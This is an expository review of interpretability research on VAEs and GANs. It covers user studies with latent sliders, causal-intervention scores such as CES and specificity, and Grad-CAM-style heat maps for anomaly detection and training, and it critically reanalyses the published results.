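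Even when the model had perfect scores, people left a quarter of the dSprites questions unsolved. The experiment used only three models per dataset, two of them extremes, so it provides little evidence about small differences in score. The methods compared on dSprites in the previous section had average MIGs between 0.04 and 0.18. We don't know whether anyone using the sliders would notice such a difference.

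### Static pictures are a worse test

In a more conventional task, the other 60 participants saw one output and guessed whether a hidden coordinate was low, medium or high, using either printed traversals or example outputs sorted by that coordinate's value. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

This task did not reliably distinguish the models. With sorted examples from Sinelines, people did better on the autoencoder (81% correct) than on the ground truth (65%). Ross and colleagues give two reasons. The autoencoder's low and high examples varied so little that people could match them by eye, and rotations near zero and near a full turn look the same even in a perfect model. Participants also reported nearly equal confidence for every model.

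The layout also affected how well people read the traversals. When these were printed from left to right, people struggled to read a shape's horizontal position but almost always got its vertical position right. Papers on disentanglement usually offer static traversals of this kind as evidence, so their readers may be misjudging the models in the same way.

### Handwritten digits

Because the slider task needs no list of true factors, researchers can run it on real data. Ross and colleagues did so with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and another 105 online participants. Each used a single model for seven questions. The β-TC-VAE appeared in two versions, one of which received each digit's label in training and offered the choice of digit as an extra control. There was also one GAN, InfoGAN, whose training keeps some of the latent coordinates informative about the image. With five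 continuous coordinates, the results were:

| Model | Solved | Difficulty (1–7) | Error (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 | 15.7 |
| VAE | 40% | 5.9 | 18.6 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 | 21.3 |
| β-TC-VAE | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| β-TC-VAE with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |

The ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder, despite its reputation for more interpretable codes. The β-TC-VAE did better, which is encouraging for methods developed on drawn shapes. The clearest improvement came with the labels. In a separate session, ten students tried three of the models while thinking aloud, and all ten commented on being able to choose the digit, a control whose meaning people had supplied in advance.

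The comparison probably makes the autoencoder look easier to use than it was, because Ross and colleagues kept only participants who solved at least one of the seven questions. In versions with ten coordinates, 88% of participants remained for the model with labels and only 42% for the autoencoder, so the autoencoder's 35% success rate leaves out many people who solved none of the questions.

### Success without understanding

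None of the ten students described the autoencoder as comprehensible, yet online participants solved 38% of its questions. The students' accounts suggest that people could do this without understanding the sliders. When the sliders made no sense to them, the students moved one until the agreement percentage peaked, then went on to the next. One student said this took so little thought that you could hold a conversation at the same time, so a solved question is weak evidence of understanding.

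Ross and colleagues have better evidence than the success rate alone. The students could name the sliders, and for the model with labels their names often agreed, with several independently calling one slider "rotation" or "skew". Hardly anyone named the autoencoder's sliders. People also improved most consistently over the session with the models that seemed easier to understand, as one would expect if they were learning what the sliders did.

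A smaller range of images, which would make random adjustments succeed more often, does not seem to explain why people did better with some models. The β-TC-VAE reconstructs digits worst, which suggests a narrow range, but people did better with the version with labels, which reconstructs them better. The Sinelines formula, which reproduces every curve exactly, had the highest success rate of all.

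Understanding can also fall while the success rate stays about the same. When the model with labels went from five coordinates to ten, the online participants' success rate fell only from 73% to 71%, but the students' agreement that they understood many of the coordinates fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. The comparison is rough because the two measures come from different groups, with only five students per version.

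Mastering every slider would not teach a participant how the network works inside. The task depends only on which output each code produces, so participants would get the same results with any two networks that give the same outputs for the same codes, even if their internals differ. For example, the ground-truth model for Sinelines is one line of arithmetic. A neural network with tens of thousands of weights could reproduce its outputs perfectly, and a participant who had learned the frequency slider would still not know how those weights produce a sine wave. The participant also wouldn't learn what the model cannot generate, since every target is one of its own outputs.

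### Larger GANs: LatentGandr and PolyGandr

Five sliders are manageable, but StyleGAN2, a GAN that produces realistic photographs, has a latent code of 512 numbers. An earlier tool, GANSlider, runs PCA on a large sample of codes and gives the user sliders for the few directions in which the codes vary most. *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the latent space into neighbourhoods and runs PCA separately in each. The user picks a neighbourhood from a map, then explores its main directions through grids of generated pictures.

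Fifteen university students recreated the same six generated pictures of wild animals with each tool, without a time limit. Both tools offered eight directions and neither displayed an agreement score, so students could not simply try to raise a percentage, as Ross and colleagues' participants had done.

The students came about equally close to the targets with both tools, but needed more interactions and more time with LatentGandr. Li and colleagues show a case in which LatentGandr's picture looks closer to the target despite a larger measured distance, but that is their own judgment of a selected example. In a separate measurement without users, six local directions had described the latent codes more accurately than eight global ones, but this advantage did not lead to better reconstructions by people.

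The students found it slightly unclear what each control did in both tools. Some controls changed several features at once, and some overlapped. LatentGandr gave them a better starting point, and GANSlider was more intuitive for fine adjustments. The study compared two interfaces to a latent space but didn't test the raw coordinates, so it doesn't show how much either interface helps a person understand the GAN.

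The same group's next tool lets a user choose a starting image and two contrasting examples, such as a young face and an old one. It then adds a multiple of the difference between the examples' codes to the starting image's code. *PolyGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this on StyleGAN2 faces and cats and on chairs from Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, but the group did not test it with users on either model. Their only user session was a 40-minute walkthrough with an engineer who designs structures that unfold from cut flat sheets. The engineer liked the map for broad exploration, but recovered from unworkable designs largely by trial and error. That version of the tool contained only quadrilaterals and a geometric solver, with no learned generative model, so the session is not evidence about whether people can understand a GAN.

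### How often researchers test explanations on people

Tests on people appear uncommon in the wider field. *Explainable Generative AI*, the Jyväskylä review, covers 18 earlier reviews and 45 primary studies. Of the primary studies, 25 concern transformers (the architecture behind large language models), 11 concern GANs and 6 concern VAEs. At least one covers both GANs and VAEs, so about a third of the primary studies concern one or both. Not all of these explain the generator itself. One, for example, explains how a detector spots fake images by looking for the traces that generators leave in them.

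The reviewers call survey-based evaluation "rare" and cite a single example, in which people worked with a generative model through a sand playground. They list 13 studies with at least one unevaluated explanation technique, and four of those studies involve GANs or VAEs. Numerical metrics were the most common form of evaluation, but many measured the model's performance rather than the quality of the explanation. In *Explainability in Generative AI*, an earlier overview of nine reviews, Kumarage and Saarela had noted the lack of a standard way to evaluate such explanations.

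The 2026 review doesn't give a total for tests on people, and the number is hard to work out from its categories because it counts user satisfaction scores as metrics and think-aloud comments as anecdotal evidence. As a rough indication, it cites ten studies as reporting gains in users' trust, satisfaction or performance when they received explanations, and only one of these is also among the GAN and VAE studies it lists. Greater trust or satisfaction also doesn't necessarily mean better understanding.

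These figures probably leave out some relevant work, because the search required phrases such as "explainable AI" and "generative AI", while research on latent codes more often uses words like "interpretable" and "disentangled". The search covered 2020 to April 2025, but the earliest of the 45 primary studies dates from 2022, so the slider experiments of 2021 are not included.

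## Interventions inside VAEs trained on images and on tables

Researchers intervene inside a VAE to find out how it turns a code into an output. This kind of work is called mechanistic interpretability, and most of it concerns language models and classifiers. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines a mechanistic explanation as a description of internal variables and causal pathways that predicts new examples and can be tested through interventions.

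Roy, Misra and colleagues ran two large studies of VAEs. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025, the "image study"), they trained six kinds of VAE on five image datasets with three random seeds each, for a total of 90 models. In *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (2026, the "table study"), they trained five kinds on four tables of records and on dSprites, for a total of 75 models. All the models with continuous codes had ten latent coordinates.

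### Four places to intervene

Roy and colleagues intervene at four levels, which are easiest to follow with a dSprites picture of a heart:

1. Change the input. Move the heart to the right, keep everything else the same, encode both pictures and see which coordinates and inner activations differ.
2. Change a latent coordinate. Encode the picture, set one coordinate to values from −3 to +3, decode each result and measure how far the output moves. This is a traversal with a number attached.
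3. Patch an activation. Run the network on picture A, but replace the value of one inner neuron with the value it had for picture B.
4. Measure mediation. Run the original picture, but give one component the activations it had for the changed picture. If the full change moves the latent code by 2.0 and this partial change moves it by 0.5, the component mediates a quarter of the effect.

Parts of this framework predate the image study, which presents it as the first general-purpose framework of its kind for VAEs. In *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018) sorted the inner channels of a β-VAE into three groups by the part of the image each channel affected, then swapped groups between two faces from the model. Swapping a group transferred the background, the face or the hair and left the rest of the image largely unchanged.

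Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, replaced one latent coordinate with a value drawn from those of the encoded data, decoded the result and encoded it again to see which coordinates had changed. In a β-VAE trained on 3DShapes, coordinate 4 was correlated with the object's size. Interventions showed that the size depended mainly on coordinate 20, and that changing coordinate 20 also changed coordinate 4. The DCI score, which uses only correlations, had attributed size to coordinate 4.

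*Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three assumptions that can fail in patching: that the chosen components account for every causal pathway, that the patch does not activate a normally dormant pathway, and that the measured quantity reflects the property of interest. The third matters most here because Roy and colleagues compute three new scores from their interventions.

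### Strength, specificity and modularity

Causal effect strength (CES) measures how much a coordinate changes the output. For coordinate i, the image study defines it as

CES(i) = E‖D(z) − D(z̃ᵢ)‖²

where D is the decoder, z is the code of an image and z̃ᵢ is the same code with coordinate i set to another value. The double bars with the square mean the sum of squared pixel differences, and E averages over images.

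CES doesn't show what changed. Turning 40 black pixels white gives a value of 40, and so does brightening 4,000 pixels by 0.1. CES also depends on the kind of image. The plain VAE averages 8.2 on black-and-white dSprites and 22.8 on 3DShapes, where each pixel has three colour values, so only comparisons within a dataset mean much.

Specificity measures how concentrated the change is. It equals 1/(H + ε), where H is the entropy of the pixels' shares of the total change and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With natural logarithms, a change spread evenly over 100 pixels scores about 0.22, and one spread evenly over all 4,096 pixels scores 0.12.

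Modularity is supposed to show whether different factors use different parts of a layer. One changes each factor in the input, records how every neuron in the layer responds, and computes

1 − average |correlation| between the responses to different factors

The modularity score gives a strange result on dSprites. The β-VAE has the best DCI disentanglement there, but its latent layer has a modularity of 0.001, which would mean that moving a shape and resizing it produce almost perfectly correlated responses. That could not happen if each factor had its own coordinate. Either the β-VAE's code is much more mixed than its DCI implies, or the modularity score doesn't measure separation as intended.

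### Does disentanglement cost causal strength?

The main claim of the image study is that disentanglement comes at the expense of CES. The plain VAE and the β-VAE with β = 4 compare as follows:

| Dataset | Factors | DCI, plain | DCI, β-VAE | CES, plain | CES, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 5 | 0.100 | 0.305 | 8.23 | 5.02 |
| 3DShapes | 6 | 0.669 | 0.805 | 22.85 | 18.84 |
| MPI3D (robot arm) | 7 | no valid score | no valid score | 4.72 | 2.62 |
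| CelebA (celebrities) | 10 | 0.099 | 0.087 | 15.86 | 14.85 |
| SmallNORB (toys) | 5 | 0.268 | 0.223 | 3.40 | 2.37 |

With a heavier KL term, CES falls on all five datasets, but DCI rises on only two. On MPI3D, where the DCI computation failed numerically, the MIG fell from 0.085 to 0.049. So a heavier KL term reliably weakens the coordinates and sometimes disentangles them. The study concludes that the trade-off holds for every dataset, but its table doesn't support this.

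Roy and colleagues also correlate CES with DCI across architectures and find −0.947 on dSprites and −0.977 on 3DShapes, but both correlations come from very few points. Recomputing them from the published averages shows that the dSprites figure uses five points and the 3DShapes figure uses four, because it leaves out DIP-VAE-II, which had a failed run. The dSprites correlation depends on the β-VAE. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which can't be distinguished from chance with four points. The 3DShapes correlation is more robust. It is −0.92 with DIP-VAE-II included and stays strong without the β-VAE.

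The evidence for the dSprites gain in DCI is also weaker than it appears. The study's 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, but the plain VAE's extends two standard deviations either side of the mean and the β-VAE's only one. If both extended two, the β-VAE's interval would run from about 0.05 to 0.56 and contain all of the plain VAE's. The gain is probably still real, because even the worst of the three β-VAE runs scored 0.157. In a separate sweep with one seed, raising β from 1 to 16 

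lowered CES steadily from 8.1 to 3.1 and raised DCI unevenly from 0.09 to 0.57.

A causal score can rise as disentanglement improves. Leeb and colleagues measured the share of each coordinate's effect that goes to a single factor, so the coordinate's overall strength largely cancels out. In their 3DShapes models with 12 coordinates, this score rose from 0.44 at β = 1 to 0.71 at β = 8. A β-VAE's coordinates can therefore have weaker effects that are more concentrated on single factors.

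### One objective under two names

The β-TC-VAE is designed to give extra weight to the total correlation, one of the three parts of the KL term. The image study gives all three parts a weight of 1, so they add up to the ordinary KL term and the model is a plain VAE. Its scores on dSprites are therefore almost identical to the VAE's (a DCI of 0.090 against 0.100, and a CES of 8.234 against 8.231), and the comparison doesn't test the effect of the extra weight. The table study does give the total correlation extra weight, and there the two models differ.

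The duplicate still provides an accidental check on noise, because the two versions of the plain VAE differ in DCI by 0.018 on CelebA. The β-VAE scores only 0.012 below the better version, yet Roy and colleagues take the CelebA results as evidence that disentanglement penalties hurt when attributes are correlated. On SmallNORB, they name the β-TC-VAE the best model, with a DCI of 0.268, but the plain VAE has the same score.

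Their choice of FactorVAE as the best model on MPI3D is wrong by the score they use. Its MIG is 0.079, lower than that of DIP-VAE-II (0.105) and the two plain VAEs (0.088 and 0.085). Their broader point that no method is best everywhere still holds, but Locatello and colleagues had already shown it with far more models.

Roy and colleagues also propose a rule for when β-VAEs fail. They argue that a strong KL term switches coordinates off, which does harm once the number of factors approaches the number of coordinates. MPI3D fits this rule because it has seven factors and only eight of the ten coordinates stayed active (a CES above 1). SmallNORB doesn't fit, because it has five factors, the same number as dSprites, and the β-VAE's DCI still fell. On dSprites, all ten coordinates stayed active by this threshold, although the explanation requires the β-VAE to have switched several off.

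### Codes made of discrete entries

The sixth architecture, VQ-VAE, uses a learned list called the codebook, which here has 512 entries, instead of a normally distributed code. It replaces the encoder's output with the nearest entry, so a small change to a coordinate may have no effect because the nearest entry stays the same.

Roy and colleagues report that CES is close to zero for VQ-VAE on every dataset, and conclude that continuous interventions fail on discrete codes. CES is that low on dSprites (0.17), but on 3DShapes it is 9.4, about 40% of the plain VAE's value, and all ten coordinates count as active.

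The snapping and the distance between entries together explain both results. Suppose two entries differ in only one coordinate, with values of 0 and 4. A sweep from 0 to 3 passes the halfway point at 2 and switches to the other entry. If the values are 0 and 10, the halfway point is 5, so the same sweep has no effect. A VQ-VAE has no KL term pulling its codes towards a standard normal, so the range from −3 to +3 has no special meaning for those codes. CES therefore partly measures the spacing of the codebook.

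Specificity fails more obviously. It exceeds 200,000 for VQ-VAE on dSprites, compared with about 0.19 for the other models. When nearly all of a tiny change falls on one pixel, the entropy is close to zero and the score is close to 1/ε, so a coordinate with almost no effect gets an extremely high specificity score.

Roy and colleagues suggest swapping codebook entries instead, but leave this to future work. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) work with the entries directly. They train a classifier to recognise a category from the entries that make up a generated image, then use its gradients to find the most important ones. To check the result, they mask the corresponding regions of the image and measure how much confidence four separate image classifiers lose. In one application, pictures generated from the neutral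 prompt "doctor" contained an average of 8.55 entries associated with white doctors and 2.32 associated with Black doctors. The masking test shows which regions make a category recognisable, but testing whether a given entry makes the generator draw that category would require swapping the entry inside the code.

### How far to move a coordinate

Sweeping every coordinate from −3 to +3 is also questionable for ordinary VAEs. If the codes of real data have a standard deviation of only 0.1 along some coordinate, a value of 3 is 30 standard deviations away (the table study gives 300, an arithmetic error). The decoder was not trained on such codes, so its response to them is weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

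In the table study, Roy and colleagues therefore scale the sweep to each coordinate's effective spread, which they define as the larger of the standard deviation of its means μ across the dataset and its typical noise σ for a single example. They move the coordinate up to three effective spreads either side of its mean and average the absolute change in the output over 51 evenly spaced points.

Evenly spaced points between −3 and +3 lie 1.5 from the centre on average. If the decoder responds linearly and moving a coordinate by one unit changes an output value by 0.2, the fixed sweep gives a CES of 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30. If the coordinate's effective spread is 0.1, the scaled sweep gives 0.03, so the fixed sweep overstates the coordinate's effect tenfold. The overstatement would be a hundredfold with the image study's formula, which squares the change.

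Other researchers have also abandoned the fixed range. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, found that ranges centred on each example's μ were better for identifying informative coordinates. *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models* (2025) takes the range from the smallest and largest values in a batch of 128 images, because some coordinates had a standard deviation far below 1.

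But the tenfold case should be rare. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation* (Kalinin, 2026) shows that in an ideally trained VAE, each coordinate has a mean of zero across the dataset and an average μ² + σ² of exactly 1. If the sum were smaller, stretching the coordinate would lower the KL term, and the decoder could undo the stretch without hurting reconstruction. Since the averages of μ² and σ² add up to 1, at least one of them is ½ or more. If σ is similar for all examples, the effective spread is therefore at least about 0.71, and the fixed sweep overstates CES by a factor of at most 1.4. Real training may not reach this ideal, so scaling the sweep is a sensible precaution, but it probably changes less than Roy and colleagues suggest.

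### Why the β-VAE collapsed on tables

The table study's most striking result is on Adult, a set of census records with about 100 columns after encoding. The β-VAE's CES on this dataset is about 0.0003, compared with 0.078 for a plain VAE, so moving any of the β-VAE's latent coordinates has almost no effect on its output. CES in this study is an average change per output value, so it can't be compared with the image study's figures.

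| Dataset | CES, plain | CES, β-VAE | Error, plain | Error, β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 0.477 | 0.951 |
| Credit Default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 0.246 | 0.523 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 0.297 | 0.791 |
| Wine Quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 0.361 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 0.246 | 0.260 |

On Adult, the β-VAE seems to have learned little more than the average record. Its mean squared error is 0.951 to three decimals in all three runs. With columns scaled to a variance of 1, a decoder that ignored its code and always returned the average record would have an error of about 1.

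Roy and colleagues conclude that the problem depends on the type of data. The linear VAE's threshold suggests a more specific reason. A direction in the data loses its coordinate when its variance λ is below βs², where s² is the noise variance. Kalinin derives the same threshold for a VAE that has to distinguish two equally common kinds of example. With β = 4 and s² = 1, the threshold is 4. Moving a shape changes many pixels at once, and their variances add up. If 100 pixels change together with a variance of 0.1 each, λ is 10 and the direction keeps its coordinate. A single scaled column has a λ of 1 and loses its coordinate. At least five scaled columns would have to be perfectly correlated to keep one.

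Lang and colleagues reach a similar view from their own experiments. They expect tables to contain less redundancy than images, so that a KL penalty suited to images may discard real information. To avoid this, they penalise the distance between the KL term and a target value that rises during training, which lets the code carry some information.

On this reading, the collapse shows the risk of using β = 4 without tuning it. The table study tested only that value, so it can't show whether β = 1.5 would have worked on Adult. The advice not to copy settings from image benchmarks seems sound.

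### What CES adds to reconstruction error

Across all 75 models in the table study, CES and reconstruction error have a correlation of −0.886. A linear fit on the error alone would therefore account for about 78% of the variation in CES. The error is much easier to measure, so it is unclear what the interventions add.

Roy and colleagues argue that reconstruction error is part of the mechanism behind a low CES. A strong KL term limits the code, which worsens the reconstruction, so changing a coordinate has little effect on the output. This is plausible for the β-VAE, but it also means that the low CES was predictable from the error. Their better evidence comes from Credit Default, where three architectures have similar errors of about 0.25 but CES values of 0.157, 0.160 and 0.183. They also report that the architectures rank in the same order, with smaller differences, after they subtract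 the part of CES that the error predicts.

They also say that CES still separates the architectures on dSprites, where errors are all similar. The nine significant comparisons they cite don't support this, because they pool all five datasets, including the tables on which the β-VAE collapsed.

The abstract's claim that VAEs trained on tables have about 50% lower modularity than those trained on images also needs correcting. It holds for the plain VAE (0.087 for tables, 0.167 for images), but the averages over all five architectures differ by only 26% (0.092 and 0.125), and the β-VAE has higher modularity when trained on tables.

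Even the 26% is hard to interpret. This study redefines modularity as the degree to which each coordinate responds to a single group of input features, such as the demographic columns. For dSprites, Roy and colleagues assigned each pixel to the factor that affects it most and then shifted whole groups of pixels, which produces pictures that the drawing program could never make. The average modularity was 0.099 with the meaningful groups and 0.080 with random ones, so most of the score does not depend on what the groups mean.

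Specificity was the best predictor of how well a simple classifier could use the latent code. Its correlation with the area under the classifier's ROC curve was 0.46. This correlation may largely reflect which datasets are easy, because the 75 models again come from five datasets with different prediction tasks. On dSprites, average specificity hardly varies between architectures (0.039 to 0.047), while it varies a great deal among the models trained on tables.

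### Why whole layers cannot be told apart

Patching and mediation could in principle show where in the encoder a factor is processed. The table study found nearly the same patching effect at every layer, and mediation close to 1 everywhere. Roy and colleagues correctly attribute this to the architecture. Their encoder is a chain in which each layer receives only the output of the previous one. If all of a layer's activations are replaced with those from picture B, every later layer computes what it would have computed for picture B, so the final code is B's whichever layer is patched. Freezing a layer likewise blocks the whole effect of a changed input.

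They add that the image study escaped this limitation because it used convolutional encoders. But those encoders are also chains, made of three convolutional layers and a linear one. For a change of shape, the image study reports mediation of 0.139 in the first convolutional layer, 0.120 in the second and 0.001 in the third, and concludes that the early layers mediate most of the effect. Everything that reaches the latent code has to pass through the third layer, so 0.001 can't mean that the layer carries no information about shape. The value must depend on which activations the calculation replaced or held fixed.

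The image study also includes a test meant to show that each level of intervention is necessary. Removing the latent interventions reduced CES and specificity to zero, and removing the input interventions reduced modularity to zero. These results are true by definition, because the scores are computed from the measurements those interventions provide. Removing activation patching changed none of the scores.

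Patching parts of a layer can still be informative, as Besserve and colleagues showed with channels for face, hair and background. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for features finer than single coordinates in Dora-VAE, which encodes three-dimensional shapes. They used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 512 features, about eight of which were active for each of the 4,096 short codes that describe an object.

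Many features corresponded to a region of space, such as a band along one axis. Miao and colleagues tested whether the decoder used these features by reducing one at a time to zero in steps and measuring how much the reconstruction worsened. They did this 848,000 times on 53,000 objects. As a positional feature weakened, parts of the object disappeared and reappeared elsewhere instead of sliding there. Replacing one positional feature with another moved those parts to the second feature's region and preserved their local shape.

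Although position is continuous, Dora-VAE seems to represent it with something closer to a set of switches than to a coordinate that grows as a point moves along an axis. An average over a sweep, such as CES, would show that the output changed but not that nearly all of the change happened at one threshold.

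## Heat maps for VAEs and for GAN discriminators

A heat map over a photograph is one of the most familiar ways to explain an image classifier. A program starts with the classifier's score for a class, such as "cat", and works backwards through the network to find the parts of the photograph that affect the score most. The calculation needs an image as input and a single number as output. It can be applied to a VAE's encoder, because any latent coordinate can replace the class score, and to a GAN's discriminator, which already outputs a single number.

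### From a latent coordinate to a heat map

Liu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, adapted Grad-CAM, a popular method for classifiers. They start from a latent coordinate zᵢ and a convolutional layer of the encoder, in which each channel k has a coarse map of activations Aₖ over the image. The heat map takes three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of zᵢ with respect to every activation in the layer, which is how much zᵢ would change if that activation rose slightly.
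2. Average the gradients over each channel's map. This gives the channel a single weight, αₖ.
3. Add up the maps using these weights, and set negative values to zero.

Mⁱ = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose a layer has two channels with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. Where their activations are 2 and 1, the heat map has the value 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. Where they are 0.2 and 3, the sum is −0.5, which is replaced with 0 in the heat map because it is negative.

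Setting negative values to zero makes sense for a class score, because people want to know what made the network answer "cat". But the sign of a latent coordinate is arbitrary. One VAE may assign high values to shapes on the right, while another with the same training loss may assign them low values. Flipping the sign of zᵢ also flips the signs of the weights, so the first position in the example would get zero and the second 0.5. Two equally good versions of the same VAE can therefore produce heat maps that highlight different parts of the image.

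### Finding defects and lesions

Liu and colleagues used the maps mainly to locate anomalies. They trained a VAE only on normal images, gave it an abnormal one, added up the means μ of all the latent coordinates and drew the heat map for that sum. The sum is a questionable measure of abnormality because positive and negative means cancel. Means of 3 and −3 add up to zero, which is a sum an ordinary image could also have.

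The maps nevertheless looked sensible on handwritten digits. With a VAE trained only on the digit 1, the map for a 7 highlighted the horizontal bar at the top. Liu and colleagues measured how well the maps located anomalies using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous pixel gets a higher value than a randomly chosen normal one. On UCSD Ped1, a set of videos of a footpath in which cars and bicycles count as anomalies, the maps scored between 0.89 and 0.92, depending on the layer. The usual method, which looks for pixels that the VAE reconstructs badly, scored 0.86.

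The third test used MVTec-AD, a set of 5,354 photographs of objects and materials, some with defects. The maps scored 0.98 on hazelnuts and 0.95 on leather, but only 0.74 on capsules, where an ordinary autoencoder scored 0.94. Liu and colleagues reported better results than the competing methods on most object categories.

A student team tried to replicate these experiments for a reproducibility challenge in 2020. Their report, *Paper Replication:Towards Visually Explaining Variational Autoencoders*, confirms the results on digits. But on UCSD Ped1 the heat maps did worse than the team's own baseline, and the MVTec-AD results did not support the claim of state-of-the-art performance. The released code covered only the digits, so the students had to build the rest themselves, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

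A detector can also have a high AUROC but give poor results when anomalies are small. In a scan with 100 lesion pixels and 9,900 healthy ones, a detector that flags 90% of the lesion and 5% of the healthy tissue flags 585 pixels, of which 495 are healthy. Its Dice score, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the flagged area and the lesion, is only 0.26.

Silva-Rodríguez, Naranjo and Dolz (2022), in *Constrained unsupervised anomaly segmentation*, report both scores for brain tumours in MRI scans:

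| Method | AUROC | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| VAE, reconstruction error | 0.940 | 0.411 |
| VAE, gradient heat maps (Liu and colleagues) | 0.941 | 0.400 |
| F-anoGAN, reconstruction error | 0.946 | 0.525 |
| Brightness threshold after contrast adjustment | 0.972 | 0.705 |
| VAE, plain activations (Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues) | 0.988 | 0.786 |

The heat maps did about as well as the reconstruction error of an ordinary VAE, and much worse than a brightness threshold, which uses no generative model. Tumours often look bright in such scans. The comparison dates from 2022, so it doesn't show how the maps compare with detectors from 2025 or 2026, but they were already far behind in 2022.

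Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the gradients contributed almost nothing. The gradient-weighted maps had a correlation of 0.98 with maps made by averaging the channels' activations. Their method therefore leaves out the gradients and trains the VAE to spread its activations evenly over healthy tissue so that a lesion stands out.

Researchers disagree about whether high or low values on the map mark an anomaly. Liu and colleagues expect high values. CAVGA, another method in the comparison, looks for anomalies where values are low, on the assumption that the network attends only to what it learned in training. CAVGA's Dice score was 0.188. In the experiments on brain scans, anomalies produced larger activations.

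### Training a VAE to keep its maps apart

Liu and colleagues also used the maps during training, to improve disentanglement. They took the heat maps A¹ and A² of two latent coordinates and added a penalty for overlap to the loss of a FactorVAE:

2 · Σ min(A¹, A²) / Σ (A¹ + A²)

The penalty is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps with no overlap. For four-cell maps with values (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), it is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5.

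On dSprites, the best disentanglement score rose from about 0.82 to 0.90 at a similar reconstruction error. The student team also found an improvement over the baseline, but a smaller one.

It is not obvious why this should help, because different properties of a shape may be visible in the same place. In *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) point out that a network can use a shape's edges to determine both its position and its size. They trained 120 VAEs on dSprites and 120 on handwritten digits, with β set to 1, 5 or 10, and measured how similar the heat maps of different coordinates were. As β rose, the maps became slightly less similar on digits (rank correlation −0.15) but more similar on dSprites (0.43).

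Even in the models with the most distinct maps, Crabbé and van der Schaar could not easily tell what a coordinate did. One coordinate, for example, responded to the interior of one square but only to the edges of another. A traversal would have been more informative, since it shows how the image changes as the coordinate varies.

### Attri-VAE: coordinates tied to clinical attributes

Assigning a meaning to a latent coordinate during training can avoid the need to guess it later. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022) did this with MRI scans of the heart in *Attri-VAE*. They tied chosen coordinates to attributes such as the volume of the left ventricle, the thickness of the heart wall, age and gender. They trained on 70 people and tested on 30, some healthy and some with a past heart attack.

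The training loss compares patients in pairs. If patient A has a larger ventricle than patient B, A should also have a higher value on the volume coordinate. For each pair, the loss is

|tanh(10 · (z_A − z_B)) − sign(a_A − a_B)|

where z is the coordinate and a is the attribute. If A's coordinate is higher by 0.3, the loss is about 0.005. If it is lower by 0.3, the loss is about 1.995. Only the order of the patients matters, so the coordinate does not have to match the volume in millilitres.

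An interpretability score measured how well a single coordinate predicted each attribute, with a maximum of 1. Wall thickness scored 0.95, compared with 0.10 for a β-VAE trained without the attributes. Moving the volume coordinate visibly enlarged the ventricle. Cetin and colleagues computed the heat map using Liu and colleagues' method, and it was warmest where the image changed most. For attributes that describe tissue texture, the changes were subtler and the maps generally had fewer warm regions.

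Gender had the highest score of all the clinical and shape attributes, at 0.98, and age scored 0.93. The encoder had learned to put this information into the code, but changing either coordinate had no visible effect on the decoded image. One could still draw a heat map for the gender coordinate, because the calculation involves only the encoder. The map would show which parts of a scan affect that coordinate, but not how the model generates an image of a heart.

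### Why GAN heat maps start from the discriminator

Researchers usually make heat maps for the discriminator because a generator's input is not an image that a map could be laid over. Tools for classifiers work on the discriminator without modification, and the resulting map shows which parts of an image lead it to classify the image as real or generated.

Heat maps can help find faults in training. *Interpreting Galaxy Deblender GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective* (2020) describes heat maps for a GAN that separates overlapping galaxies in astronomical images. The researchers followed the generator's changes during training and found a problem with their data augmentation that they say would otherwise have stayed hidden.

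Nagisetty, Graves and colleagues (2020), in *xAI-GAN*, fed such explanations back into training. An explanation method gives each pixel of a generated image an importance M between 0 and 1 for the discriminator's decision. The generator normally learns from a gradient Δ, which contains a value for every pixel. xAI-GAN replaces it with

Δ′ = Δ + α · Δ · M

where α is a small constant. With α = 0.2, the most important pixels get a gradient 20% larger than usual, and pixels with M = 0 keep their normal gradient. Nagisetty and colleagues switched this on halfway through training, because an untrained discriminator has no good reasons to explain.

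They tried three explanation methods. Saliency uses the size of the discriminator's gradient at each pixel. LIME alters the image many times and fits a simple model to the discriminator's outputs. DeepSHAP estimates each pixel's contribution relative to reference images. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images. A lower FID is better.

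| Dataset and share used | Standard GAN | Saliency | LIME | DeepSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 100% | 1.31 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.36 |
| Digits, 35% | 1.75 | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| Clothing, 100% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.06 |
| Clothing, 35% | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.24 |

Eleven of the twelve xAI-GAN results are better than the standard GAN's, and the gains are larger when data are scarce. Saliency roughly doubled the training time, while LIME multiplied it by more than 30.

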